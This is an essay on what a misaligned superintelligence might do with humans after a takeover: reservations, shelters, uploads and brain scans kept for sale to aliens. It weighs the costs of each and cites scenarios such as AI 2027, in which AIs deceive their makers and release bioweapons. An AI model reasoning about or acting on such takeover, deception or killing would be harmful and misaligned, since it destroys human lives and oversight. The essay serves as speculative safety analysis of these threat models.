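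People in a reservation could not count on earning even this much by working, because if the AI can produce more with a worker's sunlight than the worker can, it does better by taking the sunlight. Yudkowsky likewise notes that, to the Europeans who reached America, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more than the land. Some optimists appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, yet trading extra buns for Sylvania's hot dogs saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five. This calculation assumes that both countries go on existing.

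He also doubts that humans would be spared just because some AI is content with a few gigawatts. A company that built such an AI would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might create a hard-working successor to save itself trouble. Greenblatt agrees that if several AIs share power and only some want to expand quickly, those AIs will expand unless the others coordinate or fight to stop them.

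### Why delay matters more than materials

For a patient AI that values resources linearly, nearly all the loss from a reservation is the time it takes to set up. Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Preserving the Earth would delay it more, because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space, but he expects that delay to be less than three years and probably less than one. Giving humans an entire star a few decades later would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources.

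Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of reachable resources. Keeping humans only as uploads (minds recreated from brain scans and run on a computer) might take about one trillionth, or even less. He gives no figure for shelters but says they would use more resources than uploads and less than preserving the Earth.

Ord's rate of loss, about one part in five billion for each year of delay, can be used to convert these fractions into time. At that rate, a billionth equals a five-year delay, so Greenblatt's ceiling for the Earth leaves some room for error. If the AI spent a month gathering people into shelters, it would lose about 17 trillionths. A trillionth equals less than two days of delay. To keep the loss from uploads that low, the AI would have to scan eight billion brains almost without interrupting its work.

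Turchin expects an AI to gain most from killing humans early on, during its takeover and again while it takes planets apart to build collectors around the Sun. Once the collectors are finished, he puts the gain at about a trillionth, which is what the AI would lose by leaving a hole in them for the Earth's sunlight. For an AI that has spread through a galaxy, he puts it at around 10⁻³⁵. A shelter could therefore protect people through the dangerous years, after which the AI could give them far more room while giving up almost nothing. But an indifferent AI would give them only what increased its reward. If whoever rewarded the AI for sparing people asked only that they survive, they could remain in their first shelters even after the AI had filled a galaxy.

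### Choosing between forms

The acceptance rule from Matolcsi's offer compares sparing humans with killing them. An AI with several ways of sparing them will also compare these with one another. With p still standing for the probability that its world is a simulation whose makers will pay, it chooses the more expensive of two forms only if

p × extra payment > (1 − p) × extra cost.

At p = 10%, the extra payment must therefore be more than nine times the extra cost. The table applies the rule to Greenblatt's figures, treating his ceiling for the Earth as the actual cost and assuming that the shelters delay the AI by one month. Amounts are in trillionths of reachable resources.

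| What the AI keeps | Cost | Smallest payment it would accept | Extra payment needed to choose this over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1 | 9 | – |
| Living people in shelters | 17 | 153 | 144 |
| The Earth | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8,847 |

Someone who offers 9,000 trillionths for the Earth and nearly as much for uploads will get uploads. To get the Earth, they must offer enough more for it than for uploads to make up for the extra delay, and the longer that delay, the larger the difference must be.

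Matolcsi's scaled-up payments differ by 80,000 trillionths between a free Earth and uploads, which is enough to save the Earth. An AI would choose the Earth whenever p is above about 1.2% under Greenblatt's costs, or 11% under Matolcsi's upper limit for the cost of delay. At p = 10%, whether people stay free on Earth or survive only as uploads therefore depends on the estimated cost of delay.

Even 10% is a high estimate. Turchin thinks any young AI should give at least that much probability to being in a simulation, but he gives only a one in ten chance that preserving humans would make a difference, which brings the combined probability to 1%. To justify giving up extra resources, the AI would then need an extra reward about 99 times as large, and even the gap of 80,000 trillionths would fall slightly short.

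In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi offers an AI the same two planets for keeping some people alive and free in shelters as for running everyone's uploads. He wants people to stay physically alive, but an AI comparing these two offers would get no extra reward for shelters, so it would choose uploads however sure it was of being in a simulation.

A little doubt could move the AI from uploads to shelters. If each would earn it 20,000 trillionths and p = 10%, shelters become the better choice once the AI sees a 0.72% chance that the simulators will decide its uploads feel nothing and refuse to reward it. But the simulators might also not count people in a guarded dome as free, and if the AI is more worried about that, it will go back to uploads.

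### Two replies to "the cheapest form wins"

Greenblatt thinks sheltering people may take negligibly more of the AI's time and resources than uploading them. Raemon, a commenter on his essay, could not see how keeping generations of living people could take anywhere near as few resources as storing their minds. Greenblatt answered that the AI's main loss in both cases is the delay while it rounds people up to house or scan them. If that takes equally long, shelters require more only because people go on using matter and energy afterwards. Even if the AI set aside a whole star for them, the party compensating it could make up for this at p = 10% by offering just over nine more stars. Raemon came to agree that the initial slowdown was the main issue.

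This is a good reason to think that someone compensating the AI for sparing humans could easily get shelters instead of uploads. But it gives an indifferent AI no reason to build shelters unasked, since the AI will choose whichever form uses fewer resources, even if the difference is a single star. Greenblatt expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from someone who wants to satisfy people's actual preferences, and most people today would prefer to stay physically alive. Someone with that aim would offer the nine extra stars. Raemon isn't sure that people would still prefer physical survival if they had to choose between a barely adequate shelter and a much richer life as uploads.

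The other reply is that a tiny fraction of the universe is still enormous. Another commenter objects that if saving the Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it has. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches instead of filling one per cent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight liking for humans might use every galaxy for something it likes more.

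An estimated 2 × 10²¹ stars are in reach, and a billionth of them is two trillion, or about 20 galaxies the size of ours. The commenter who allowed eight tonnes per person estimates that if the AI turned that mass into the best computer physics might allow, it could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in about three billion years. He or she concludes that no misaligned AI would keep people in physical form.

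Greenblatt replies that he means caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything, even after learning how much that is. He concedes that an AI valuing only the final arrangement of matter wouldn't care in this way. But such an AI could still respond to the offer of a trade. If it values twice as many galaxies twice as much, it can weigh a loss of 20 galaxies against an offer of 180 just as it would weigh two planets against 18. The large numbers are more of a problem for whoever has to give up the 180 galaxies.

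Greenblatt separately lists other reasons the rule can fail. An AI may be so impatient that it counts a month's delay as a loss of more than one part in a million. At p = 10%, it would then want at least nine millionths of reachable resources for keeping people in shelters, about 60,000 times the amount in the table. Several AIs may be in an industrial race, and one that stopped to save humans would let a rival take a large share. An AI may also never get round to saving them. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources and are largely unrelated to the rest of their work, and an AI could have the same weakness. Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that one of these problems would stop an AI from acting on a small motivation to keep humans alive.

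### How many people would live to enter a shelter

Greenblatt's estimates cover every way people might die after a takeover. He guesses that, on average, about half of the people now alive would die, and that there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He counts people the AI uploads without their consent as dead if they would still object after reflection.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether because it cares slightly or because someone would reward it. After allowing for impatience, races and neglect, he estimates about a 70% chance that the small motivation exists and is enough. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI is motivated to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive, which would probably overcome these obstacles. He concludes that industrial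 expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

The takeover itself could kill people whom the AI would later have been willing to shelter. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the fight for power to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The possibility that the AI wants people dead, or wants to do something equally bad to them, adds about four percentage points to the risk of extinction. He puts the total risk of extinction at roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the average share of humanity killed.

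Several commenters thought Greenblatt was too optimistic about the takeover. He had compared it to human coups, which usually kill a small part of the population. One reader replied that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule over. Another suggested that a rogue AI could provoke a nuclear war and rebuild from a few surviving factories and robots. Greenblatt doubts such a war would kill even a quarter of humanity. He also thinks an AI gaining power gradually may have little use for mass killing, which would mainly provoke a stronger response.

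After further thought, he became more pessimistic about industrial expansion. He raised his estimate of the chance that it kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of an outcome effectively like extinction at about 25%. He now sees a 35% chance that the AI would care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He also sees a 75% chance that trade would provide an incentive of that size, but only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

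Raemon thinks the second condition is very demanding. Other bidders may prefer humans in storage or in some arrangement of their own design, so he gives less than a 10% chance that trade would let people simply go on living. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for humans as death. They disagree mostly about what distant bidders would want, and neither has evidence about that. Greenblatt called the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The figures are useful mainly for considering the dangers separately. A reward large enough to get shelters built would do almost nothing to prevent a massacre during the takeover.

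### How few people would count as humanity

A trading partner may want the people now alive to survive, or may only want the human species to survive. The AI can satisfy the second wish with far fewer people. A few thousand might be enough to keep the species going, and gathering them would take much less time than gathering eight billion.

*Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) combined estimates from 141 sources of how many individuals a species needs to survive, and found a median of 4,169 across 212 species. The median covers very different animals, but it fits the idea that a few thousand people would be enough.

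Conservation geneticists often use the effective population size, which measures how quickly a population loses genetic variety and is usually smaller than the headcount. *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of British otters, describes a 1980 rule that the effective size should be at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and at least 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Some researchers would double both numbers, while others think the original rule is sufficient.

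The most detailed estimates of a viable human population come from work on spacecraft that would take many generations to reach another star. Their crews, like people in a reservation, would live in a closed habitat with nobody joining them from outside. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, finds that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough for a journey of about 150 years, or five generations. He recommends 40,000, which allows for at least one severe catastrophe, and considers earlier proposals of a few hundred much too low.

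Marin and Beluffi (2018) calculate in *Computing the minimal crew* that a 6,300-year space voyage would need a crew of at least 98 people. They simulated the crew year by year, with random deaths, infertility and a disaster in year 2,500 that strikes 30% of those on board. The crew died out in about half the runs that began with 25 couples and allowed no inbreeding, but survived in every run with 98 people.

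Their number is so low because the ship controls reproduction. It can hold 500 people. As long as fewer than 450 are on board, women may have three children on average. At 450, couples must stop conceiving until enough people have died, although women already pregnant may give birth. Rules about who may have children with whom limit inbreeding. Under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out after a tenth of the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years.

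Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, gets a similar number, 110, for a settlement on Mars that receives no help from Earth. He compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours that settlers have available. A larger group can share habitats, machines and specialists, so each person has less to do. This limit on labor would hardly apply in a reservation where the AI's machines do the work. The AI could also store eggs and sperm from people it doesn't keep, so fewer people would be needed to maintain genetic diversity.

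If whoever rewards the AI for sparing humanity accepts 98 people as humanity, the AI can let more than 99.99999% of the population die and still receive its full reward. Even Smith's figure of 40,000 is only one person in 200,000.

A payer who wants to save individuals has to offer a reward for each of them. Suppose again that gathering everyone takes a month and gathering a few thousand takes negligible time. At p = 10%, the payer must add about 150 trillionths of reachable resources to save the rest, or nearly 40 stars per person. Matolcsi's deduction for killing people during the takeover is much larger, at about 25,000 stars per death if the full reward is one ten-millionth of reachable resources. Applying the same deduction to shelters would give the AI ample reason to fill them.

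### Who would run the reservation

Someone has to decide how many people a closed habitat can hold. Ten thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would pass eight billion in less than 1,400 years. The AI could keep building habitats, which would take very little of its resources once it had spread beyond the solar system, but it would do so only if whoever rewarded it for sparing humans also rewarded population growth. Otherwise it would limit births. In a very small population it would also have reason to decide who could have children together, as the rules do on Marin and Beluffi's ship.

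The AI could control movement more easily than on a free Earth, because people could not leave a dome surrounded by boiling seas or a station in orbit without its help, and they would depend on its machines for air. It could also restrict technology more easily, by refusing to supply chips and raw materials instead of watching every laboratory. Since people would be easier to guard in shelters, an indifferent AI would have another reason to prefer them. A payer who cares about freedom would have to specify whether people may choose the size of their families, travel between habitats and build their own machines. If the payer rewards only the number of people alive, the AI will settle these questions in whatever way is most convenient.

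An AI could run a reservation well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that keeps humanity around at all could look after it as well as the resources it sets aside allow. People's decisions could still be their own, since humans already obey the laws of physics in every detail without physics coercing their will. An AI that wanted its humans to flourish could certainly give them a good life inside a small habitat. An AI that wanted only the reward for keeping them would do the same if whoever gave the reward could tell a flourishing population from one that was merely alive, and gave more for the flourishing one.

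*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer about his worst nightmare, ends with a comfortable reservation for humans. An AI called U3 sets the United States and China against each other and then releases engineered diseases. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive. U3's human helpers search the ruined towns and take survivors away in trucks. For a few years U3 needs people to work for it, but by 2031 its robots outnumber them and it could safely kill everyone who is left.

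The AI builds large glass domes to protect the survivors from a poisoned biosphere and rising temperatures. The people inside tend gardens alongside friendly robots. Some learn to laugh and dance again, while others feel they are living in a retirement home or a zoo. They watch rockets cross the sky but will never find out their destinations.

The domes closely match the arrangement that Greenblatt describes, but U3 builds them without being rewarded. It still has "a grain of morality" left, which is enough for it to spend the few resources needed to keep people alive and happy. It therefore looks after everyone it finds, perhaps as many as 240 million people, and gives them gardens. An AI that spared humans only for a reward would have no reason to keep most of these people if the reward required only the survival of the species. It would build the gardens only if someone was checking whether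 the people were happy.

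## Brain scans stored for a later buyer

Keeping people in a dome means feeding them, guarding them and limiting how many children they have. An AI could avoid all this by keeping only brain scans, records detailed enough, in principle, to recreate the people's minds. Stored scans need no air or daylight and can't build a rival AI. If the AI thinks somebody might one day trade something for humans, it can kill everyone, store the scans and use the whole Earth for its own purposes.

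Soares raised this possibility in 2022 while arguing that a paperclip maker would leave humans nothing. He wrote that friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the scanned people a small part of the aliens' territory to live in. He thinks anyone who hopes for rescue by trade should talk about this sale instead of payments from other universes, because the sale doesn't depend on acausal trade.

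He doesn't regard the sale as a success for humans, or even as a bargain they made. They would have died and lost every star they could have reached, and would then depend on "the competence and compassion of aliens".

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the idea in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone and keep nothing. But even an AI that cared about its own history wouldn't need living humans, because it could preserve their brains or record the arrangement of their atoms in a digital file. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on, the AI keeps such records, and the probes it sends out to harvest stars eventually meet aliens protected by their own superintelligence. That gives the AI a reason to trade. Some of these aliens buy a copy of the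 record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes, which would make it debatable whether everyone had technically died.

### The dead in *AI 2027*

The best-known fictional account of such an archive is in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In the "race" ending, one of two, an American company keeps using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own goals, and in 2029 that successor and a Chinese AI merge their interests in a joint system called Consensus-1.

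For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the humans. Then it decides they are too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

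By 2035, laboratories, datacentres and particle colliders cover the Earth. The human scans are stored in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants. Bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves spend all day in office-like rooms, looking at displays of what is going on and excitedly approving of it, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

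The AI built the creatures because it wants constant approval now, and real people might criticise its work. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay similarly suggests that a simple imitation might satisfy an AI's wish for humans, as a soft toy can satisfy the wish for a pet. The AI keeps the scans for needs it may have later, and it doesn't have to wake anyone in the meantime. It could also grow new humans from stored genomes, but they would have none of the memories of the people who died.

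Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for 50 million light years beyond the galaxy. If a civilisation at that distance started expanding at the same time as Consensus-1, and both moved at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after 25 million years. A buyer at the border who then requested the scans from Earth would wait another 50 million years to receive them, so the AI would do better to send copies with its probes.

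### What has to go right for one person

A person in the memory bank can live again only if the scan captured enough of them and the AI kept it intact. A buyer must then turn up, want something that involves living humans, and run the scan. If each of these five things had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the person's chance of returning would be one in 32.

No one knows how much detail a scan would need. According to The Download (2026), a technology newsletter, L. Stephen Coles had his brain frozen when he died in 2014, hoping to be revived. The brain has been kept in a vat in Arizona at about −146 °C for more than a decade. His friend Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist, has rewarmed and studied pieces of it and believes the brain could live again one day. Other experts are less optimistic.

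Researchers are much further along in mapping small pieces of brain than in recreating a mind. In 2024, one team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Another team mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images took up about 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times as large as that sample. These maps mainly show which cells connect to which, and show much less about how the cells behaved when alive.

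A superintelligence would be far better at this, but it could recover only what the tissue still contained. In *AI 2027*, billions of people die within hours. A brain begins to decay soon after its blood supply stops, and robots could hardly reach all the bodies at once. The scans might be excellent for people who died near a scanner but poor for those in remote villages. An AI that expected buyers to care about quality would have a reason to scan people while they were alive, or to chill the bodies quickly.

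Advocates of brain preservation hope that later technology could fill the gaps. *Reading the Unreadable*, an article in a newsletter on the subject, takes up Ralph Merkle's 1994 argument that if enough of a brain's structure survives, future technology may be able to infer the missing or damaged pieces. The article compares this to the work of Brent Seales, a computer scientist who developed ways to unroll damaged manuscripts virtually using X-ray scans.

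The comparison supports the idea that information can survive even when it seems lost. But a stranger couldn't check recovered childhood memories the way a reader can check whether the letters recovered from a scroll form sensible sentences. If part of a scan were missing, software could fill the gap with memories typical of a person of that age and country. The person's mother would notice the difference, but she would be in the memory bank too, and an alien who wanted a convincing human might be satisfied with the result.

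Storing the scans is easier, because the AI can make many copies and correct errors by comparing them. The larger danger is that the AI will stop expecting to sell them. As its probes explore more galaxies without finding anyone, a buyer becomes less likely, and the AI may eventually prefer to use the memory for something else. But storage takes so few resources that even a very small chance of a sale could justify keeping the scans.

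### Who would buy

Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone as uploads might take about a trillionth of reachable resources. That is roughly two billion stars, or a quarter of a star per person. If the AI saw a 1% chance of meeting a buyer, it would have to expect the buyer to offer at least 25 stars per person to break even. It could accept less if it scanned people without slowing its expansion. It could also sell copies of the same scan to several buyers, since it would keep the original.

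Whether any buyer would offer this much depends on how specifically it cares about humans. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance that an AI would keep humans around because of trade with aliens at 5 to 10%, counting both acausal trade and sales to aliens that the AI expects to meet. The reader argues that general kindness isn't enough, because a meaningful share of aliens would have to be so sad that humans in particular were gone that a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for it.

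Soares mentions another reason a buyer might not need the scans. Aliens could recover human minds by simulating us on their own computers. This would be very hard for a civilisation that knew nothing about Earth except what the AI told it, but a rough record of Earth might help it begin. The AI could sell such a record without having scanned anyone in detail.

Even a kind buyer would find it hard to check that the scans came from real people. An AI with the genomes and libraries of Earth could invent people with plausible memories and sell them as victims of its takeover. This might not matter to a buyer that only wanted human-like minds, but one that wanted to rescue the dead would be buying invented people, and the real victims could be missing. The buyer could cross-check memories, such as two former neighbours' memories of their street, but a superintelligence could make those details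 match.

The number of people the AI scans depends on what it expects buyers to want. One scan might satisfy a buyer curious about how human brains work. A historian might want a few thousand people from different countries and professions, while an altruist would want everyone. The AI can't know which of these it will meet, so it has some reason to scan more people than most buyers would ask for. It would leave someone out only if scanning them took more resources than their small contribution to future sales was worth.

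Some buyers might have no use for conscious humans. A civilisation that finds a powerful AI on its border may want to know where the AI came from and what its makers trained it to do. It could learn this by searching human records, without running anyone's scan. Other buyers might run people to observe them, exhibit them or use them as leverage against someone who cares about them. Soares hopes for buyers who would give them somewhere to live, but doesn't count on it.

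*Digital People FAQ* notes that digital people could live comfortably anywhere that computers can run, so a buyer with that aim would not need to provide another Earth. The buyer could put eight billion people in a simulated world on a computer far smaller than a planet and give them as much room inside it as they liked.

### Why an AI might store people and decide later

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks the AI's uncertainty about future buyers favours storing scans over keeping people alive. When it has to choose, the AI won't yet have built planet-sized computers to work out what distant traders want, and it will be unsure whether aliens exist, whether acausal trade is real, and how much anyone would offer. Scans would let it deal with the widest range of buyers, because it could later recreate living humans and the solar system for anyone who wanted them.

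By storing scans, the AI would lose only the buyers who strongly prefer an uninterrupted solar system to an exact reconstruction of it, which the commenter considers a weirdly specific preference. Scans might also sell for more. Living humans on their own planet would appeal mainly to a particular kind of altruist, while scans would also attract buyers who want to keep humans in a kind of zoo out of curiosity.

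Some buyers might prefer scans even if living humans were available, because people who had spent millions of years in a poor shelter might no longer be much like today's humans. The wait in *AI 2027* would last a million generations, at 25 years per generation. Scans from 2030 would preserve the species as it was before the AI interfered.

This is a good argument for making scans, but it doesn't show that the AI should kill the people. The AI could keep them alive and scan them too, either harmlessly or as each person died. It could then sell to every kind of buyer. If it killed everyone, it would have nothing to offer a buyer who thinks that a reconstruction would be a different set of people. The AI would have to judge whether such buyers were likely and generous enough to make up for the extra resources that living bodies require.

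Suppose sheltering people would delay the AI by a month, so that it lost about 16 trillionths more of the reachable resources than if it uploaded them. If the AI saw only a 1% chance of meeting a buyer who insisted on continuous lives, that buyer would have to offer at least 1,600 trillionths extra, or about 32 galaxies the size of ours. But if Greenblatt is right that scanning people would delay the AI about as long as sheltering them, a few extra stars from an occasional altruist could be enough to keep people alive.

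Greenblatt thinks a natural rule for anyone who wants to respect people's wishes would be not to upload those who regard uploading as death unless there is no better option. The commenter replies that aliens could care about so many things that their wishes are unlikely to match those of humans alive today. They might respect our choices about as much as we respect those of trees, which we may protect without asking them. A far more advanced being might wish humans well and still decide that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought.

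Greenblatt and the commenter are both guessing about minds that nobody has met. Greenblatt's case is stronger if the buyers are humans from luckier worlds, since they would know what it is like to fear such a fate. But scans stored for a later sale are mostly for aliens at the border, and there the commenter's case is stronger, because aliens may have no idea why a human would object.

Greenblatt also thinks that AIs like those in *AI 2027* could have begun acausal trade well before they killed anyone, and that the killing hardly improved their chances of keeping power. Such AIs would have time to consider whether some distant party would reward them for keeping people alive. They would still have a reason to make scans, because they would know little about the aliens they might meet millions of years later, but they would have less justification for treating the scans as a complete substitute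 for living people.

### Paused uploads

Another commenter points out that an AI can store uploaded minds without running them. The AI might keep everyone paused until it met another AI that valued biological minds. This would take fewer resources than running them. The commenter thinks it would effectively be death, because such a meeting is so unlikely.

Greenblatt agrees that an upload that never runs again is dead. But he expects the AI to run some uploads if it has any motive to, because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. This is plausible for an AI that cares about humans even slightly. An AI that wants only a future sale would have no such motive unless it expected to gain something from running people now, and it may prefer to leave the originals untouched.

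An AI preparing to meet other civilisations that evolved from animals might use its billions of stored brain scans to learn how evolved minds bargain, what frightens them and when they give in. The "future study" in *AI 2027* could consist of waking people, putting them in a situation and recording what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention scenarios in which an AI occasionally runs emulations (working copies of human minds) in a controlled setting. They think most such endings are unhappy.

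So Greenblatt's reply gives some reason to expect that the AI would wake people, but no reason to expect that they would enjoy what they woke to. If only a permanent pause counts as death, someone whom the AI ran for an hour and then paused, a thousand times over, would not be dead, but they would have no life in the ordinary sense. If each run started from the original scan, they would not remember the earlier ones.

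The first attempts at revival could also go badly. *Revival of Alcor Patients*, a document about people frozen by the cryonics organisation Alcor, argues that researchers would have to test any revival method on human subjects before using it on patients, and that doing this ethically would require extensive computer simulations and emulations. An AI or a buyer without ethical scruples could run a stored scan, see what was wrong, delete the result and try again. The final version might be healthy, but each failure could have been a confused or suffering person.

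### Consent and the definition of death

Whether this counts as survival affects any estimate of how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an upload made without consent as death if the person would object on reflection, even if they would object only to what happens to them afterwards. He also counts someone as dead if the AI changes them into an extremely different person without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brain to make them approve of it.

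He counts humanity as extinct if every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover. The people in *AI 2027* would be hard to classify at that point, because the answer would depend on the kindness of aliens who have probably not yet evolved. If nobody ever runs their scans, they all died in 2030, but by the same definition they didn't die if the aliens revive them 25 million years later and they are glad of it.

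Consent is also hard to judge when the AI controls the alternatives. The first commenter imagines that it offers people death, a basic life in a shelter, or a life as an upload that is a thousand times better. Most might choose to be uploaded, but the AI would have manoeuvred them into having to choose. The commenter calls this ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt thinks such cases are messy but don't affect his numbers much.

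Asking people after they wake isn't much better. By then the AI or a buyer has had complete access to their minds and may have altered them to be grateful. Greenblatt's rule excludes such approval in principle, since a mind altered to approve doesn't count as the person reflecting, but nobody outside the buyer's computer would know what the person would have thought without the alteration.

Another commenter expects that a significant share of the population would find uploading more frightening than ordinary death. A religious person who hopes that their soul will live on might much prefer a painless death to life in a zoo owned by aliens. An AI that stored everyone in the hope of a sale would store this person too, and a buyer might not know or care about the objection.

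### Whether a copy is the same person

Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, thinks most versions of the sale involve a step that people would call death. After that step, he says, the traditional concept of death becomes dodgy, and he asks what we should say if aliens buy several copies of you, wake you billions of years later or distort your mind first. He thinks a sale is too specific an outcome to be more likely than not, and too exotic to need mentioning whenever someone explains the danger of AI, though he is happy to acknowledge it.

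Some philosophers, including Eric Olson, have defended versions of the view that a person is a living human animal. On this view, people die when their bodies stop working, and a scan is a detailed description of someone who no longer exists. Running the scan would not bring that person back, whether it was run an hour later or a billion years later. Building a new body to match the scan wouldn't either, since the result would be a different animal with the dead person's memories.

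The method of revival could matter. *Revival of Alcor Patients* describes three. Tiny robots could repair a frozen brain in place, or technicians could scan it and use the scan either to restore it or to create an emulation. If repairing the original tissue brings back the same animal, or at least the same brain, a frozen brain offers some hope that a file does not. But an AI planning a sale would have little reason to keep brains, because it can't copy them for a second customer and eight billion of them would be awkward for its probes to carry.

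The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people could survive by becoming software, and an extract from her book is titled *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*. A reader discussing it on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that radical attempts to escape death have counterintuitive results, but would still choose, as the second-best outcome, to be dead and have a powerful AI simulate their memories and personality. This preference is reasonable even for someone who believes the copy would be somebody else, since they could care about it as people care about what happens to their children. But it assumes that the copy would have a good life.

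Other philosophers hold that a person continues as long as their memories, intentions and character do. On this psychological view, a long pause is harmless, much like a night without dreams. Someone who died in 2030 and woke among aliens 25 million years later would have survived if the scan was accurate and the new mind came from it in the right way. Filling gaps with invented memories or editing the person's character would weaken the connection. If the buyer changed enough of the character, the new mind would no longer be someone for whom the original person had reason to hope.

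Multiple copies are a problem for the simplest version of this view. Suppose two buyers each wake a copy of the same woman. Both copies remember her childhood, but they are now two people with separate lives, so they can't both be identical to her, and neither has a better claim to be her. Yet it would be strange to say that she survives if one copy is woken but dies if both are. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters is being psychologically connected in the right way to someone in the future, rather than being identical to them. The woman is connected in this way to both copies.

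The buyer's view of identity would affect what the AI preserved. A compassionate buyer who shared Parfit's view might pay generously for scans. One who thought people were animals would consider the victims beyond help, and might pay only for humans who were still alive. An AI that expected mostly buyers of the second kind would have a reason to keep humans alive, but it would have to guess the buyers' views before it killed anyone.

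If Parfit is right, a kind buyer still can't make the woman safe by buying her, because the AI keeps the original scan. It can sell another copy to someone who wants to experiment on her, and that copy will be as closely connected to her as the one living happily among friends. To prevent this, the buyer would have to make sure the AI deleted every other copy, including those aboard probes in galaxies the buyer will never reach.

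## Humans kept as exhibits or as proof of good conduct

An AI could also benefit from humans without selling them, by putting them on display. Visitors from another civilisation might find humans interesting, or might want to know how the AI treats creatures that can't resist it before making an agreement with it. A display needs living people, or at least running uploads, so the AI would have to decide how they live.

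### What a curious keeper would want

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious the way humans are. They point out that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. An AI could likewise learn about the world without finding it fascinating. If it did want interesting minds, it could build more interesting ones than ours.

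Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument at more length in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the supplement to their book. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI that liked making things simple would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. The AI company xAI hopes for something similar from an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares test this kind of hope on symmetry, a less noble-sounding goal. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make a lot of car wheels. But an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange a body's atoms into something far more symmetrical and build better wheel factories.

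Even if the AI had such an odd idea of symmetry that it prized humans, it would have no reason to keep the present ones. It could clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer even more symmetrical ones, and store them wherever they take up the least space. Similarly, farmers keep hens because nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs, and many hens live in terrible conditions for that reason. Breeders have made some chickens' breasts too heavy for them to walk, and cattle farmers decide which animals mate. A wish for cheap eggs would never produce the pressure to treat hens better, which comes from people who care about hens.

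People kept as an exhibit could be treated like farm animals, which suffer because they are useful. Whoever keeps the exhibit wants something from the people inside, and can usually get more of it by controlling how they live. Other surviving humans might avoid this treatment if an advanced AI had no use for their labour. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that the species now threatened with extinction are those that people would have to give something up to preserve, whereas humans would take up a tiny part of an AI's resources.

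How the humans were controlled would depend on what interested their keeper. A historian who wanted to watch the early 21st century would have to keep people from inventing much or finding out where they were, so that their society stayed in that period. A psychologist might prefer many small populations raised under different conditions, some of them bad. A keeper who liked extremes could breed people for extreme traits, as fanciers breed dogs.

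Humans would have the best hope of freedom under an AI that, like a naturalist, wanted to see what they do when nobody interferes. But it would also leave them alone during famines and wars. It might need only one undisturbed population, and it might then want to rerun that population's history from the start with the result of one election changed.

### When curious visitors compete with kind ones

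An AI that keeps humans for a reward will arrange their lives to suit whoever offers the most. Raemon notes in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that kind bidders would have to compete with curious ones, and that even a kind bidder might aim for a fairly pleasant zoo that also served some other purpose.

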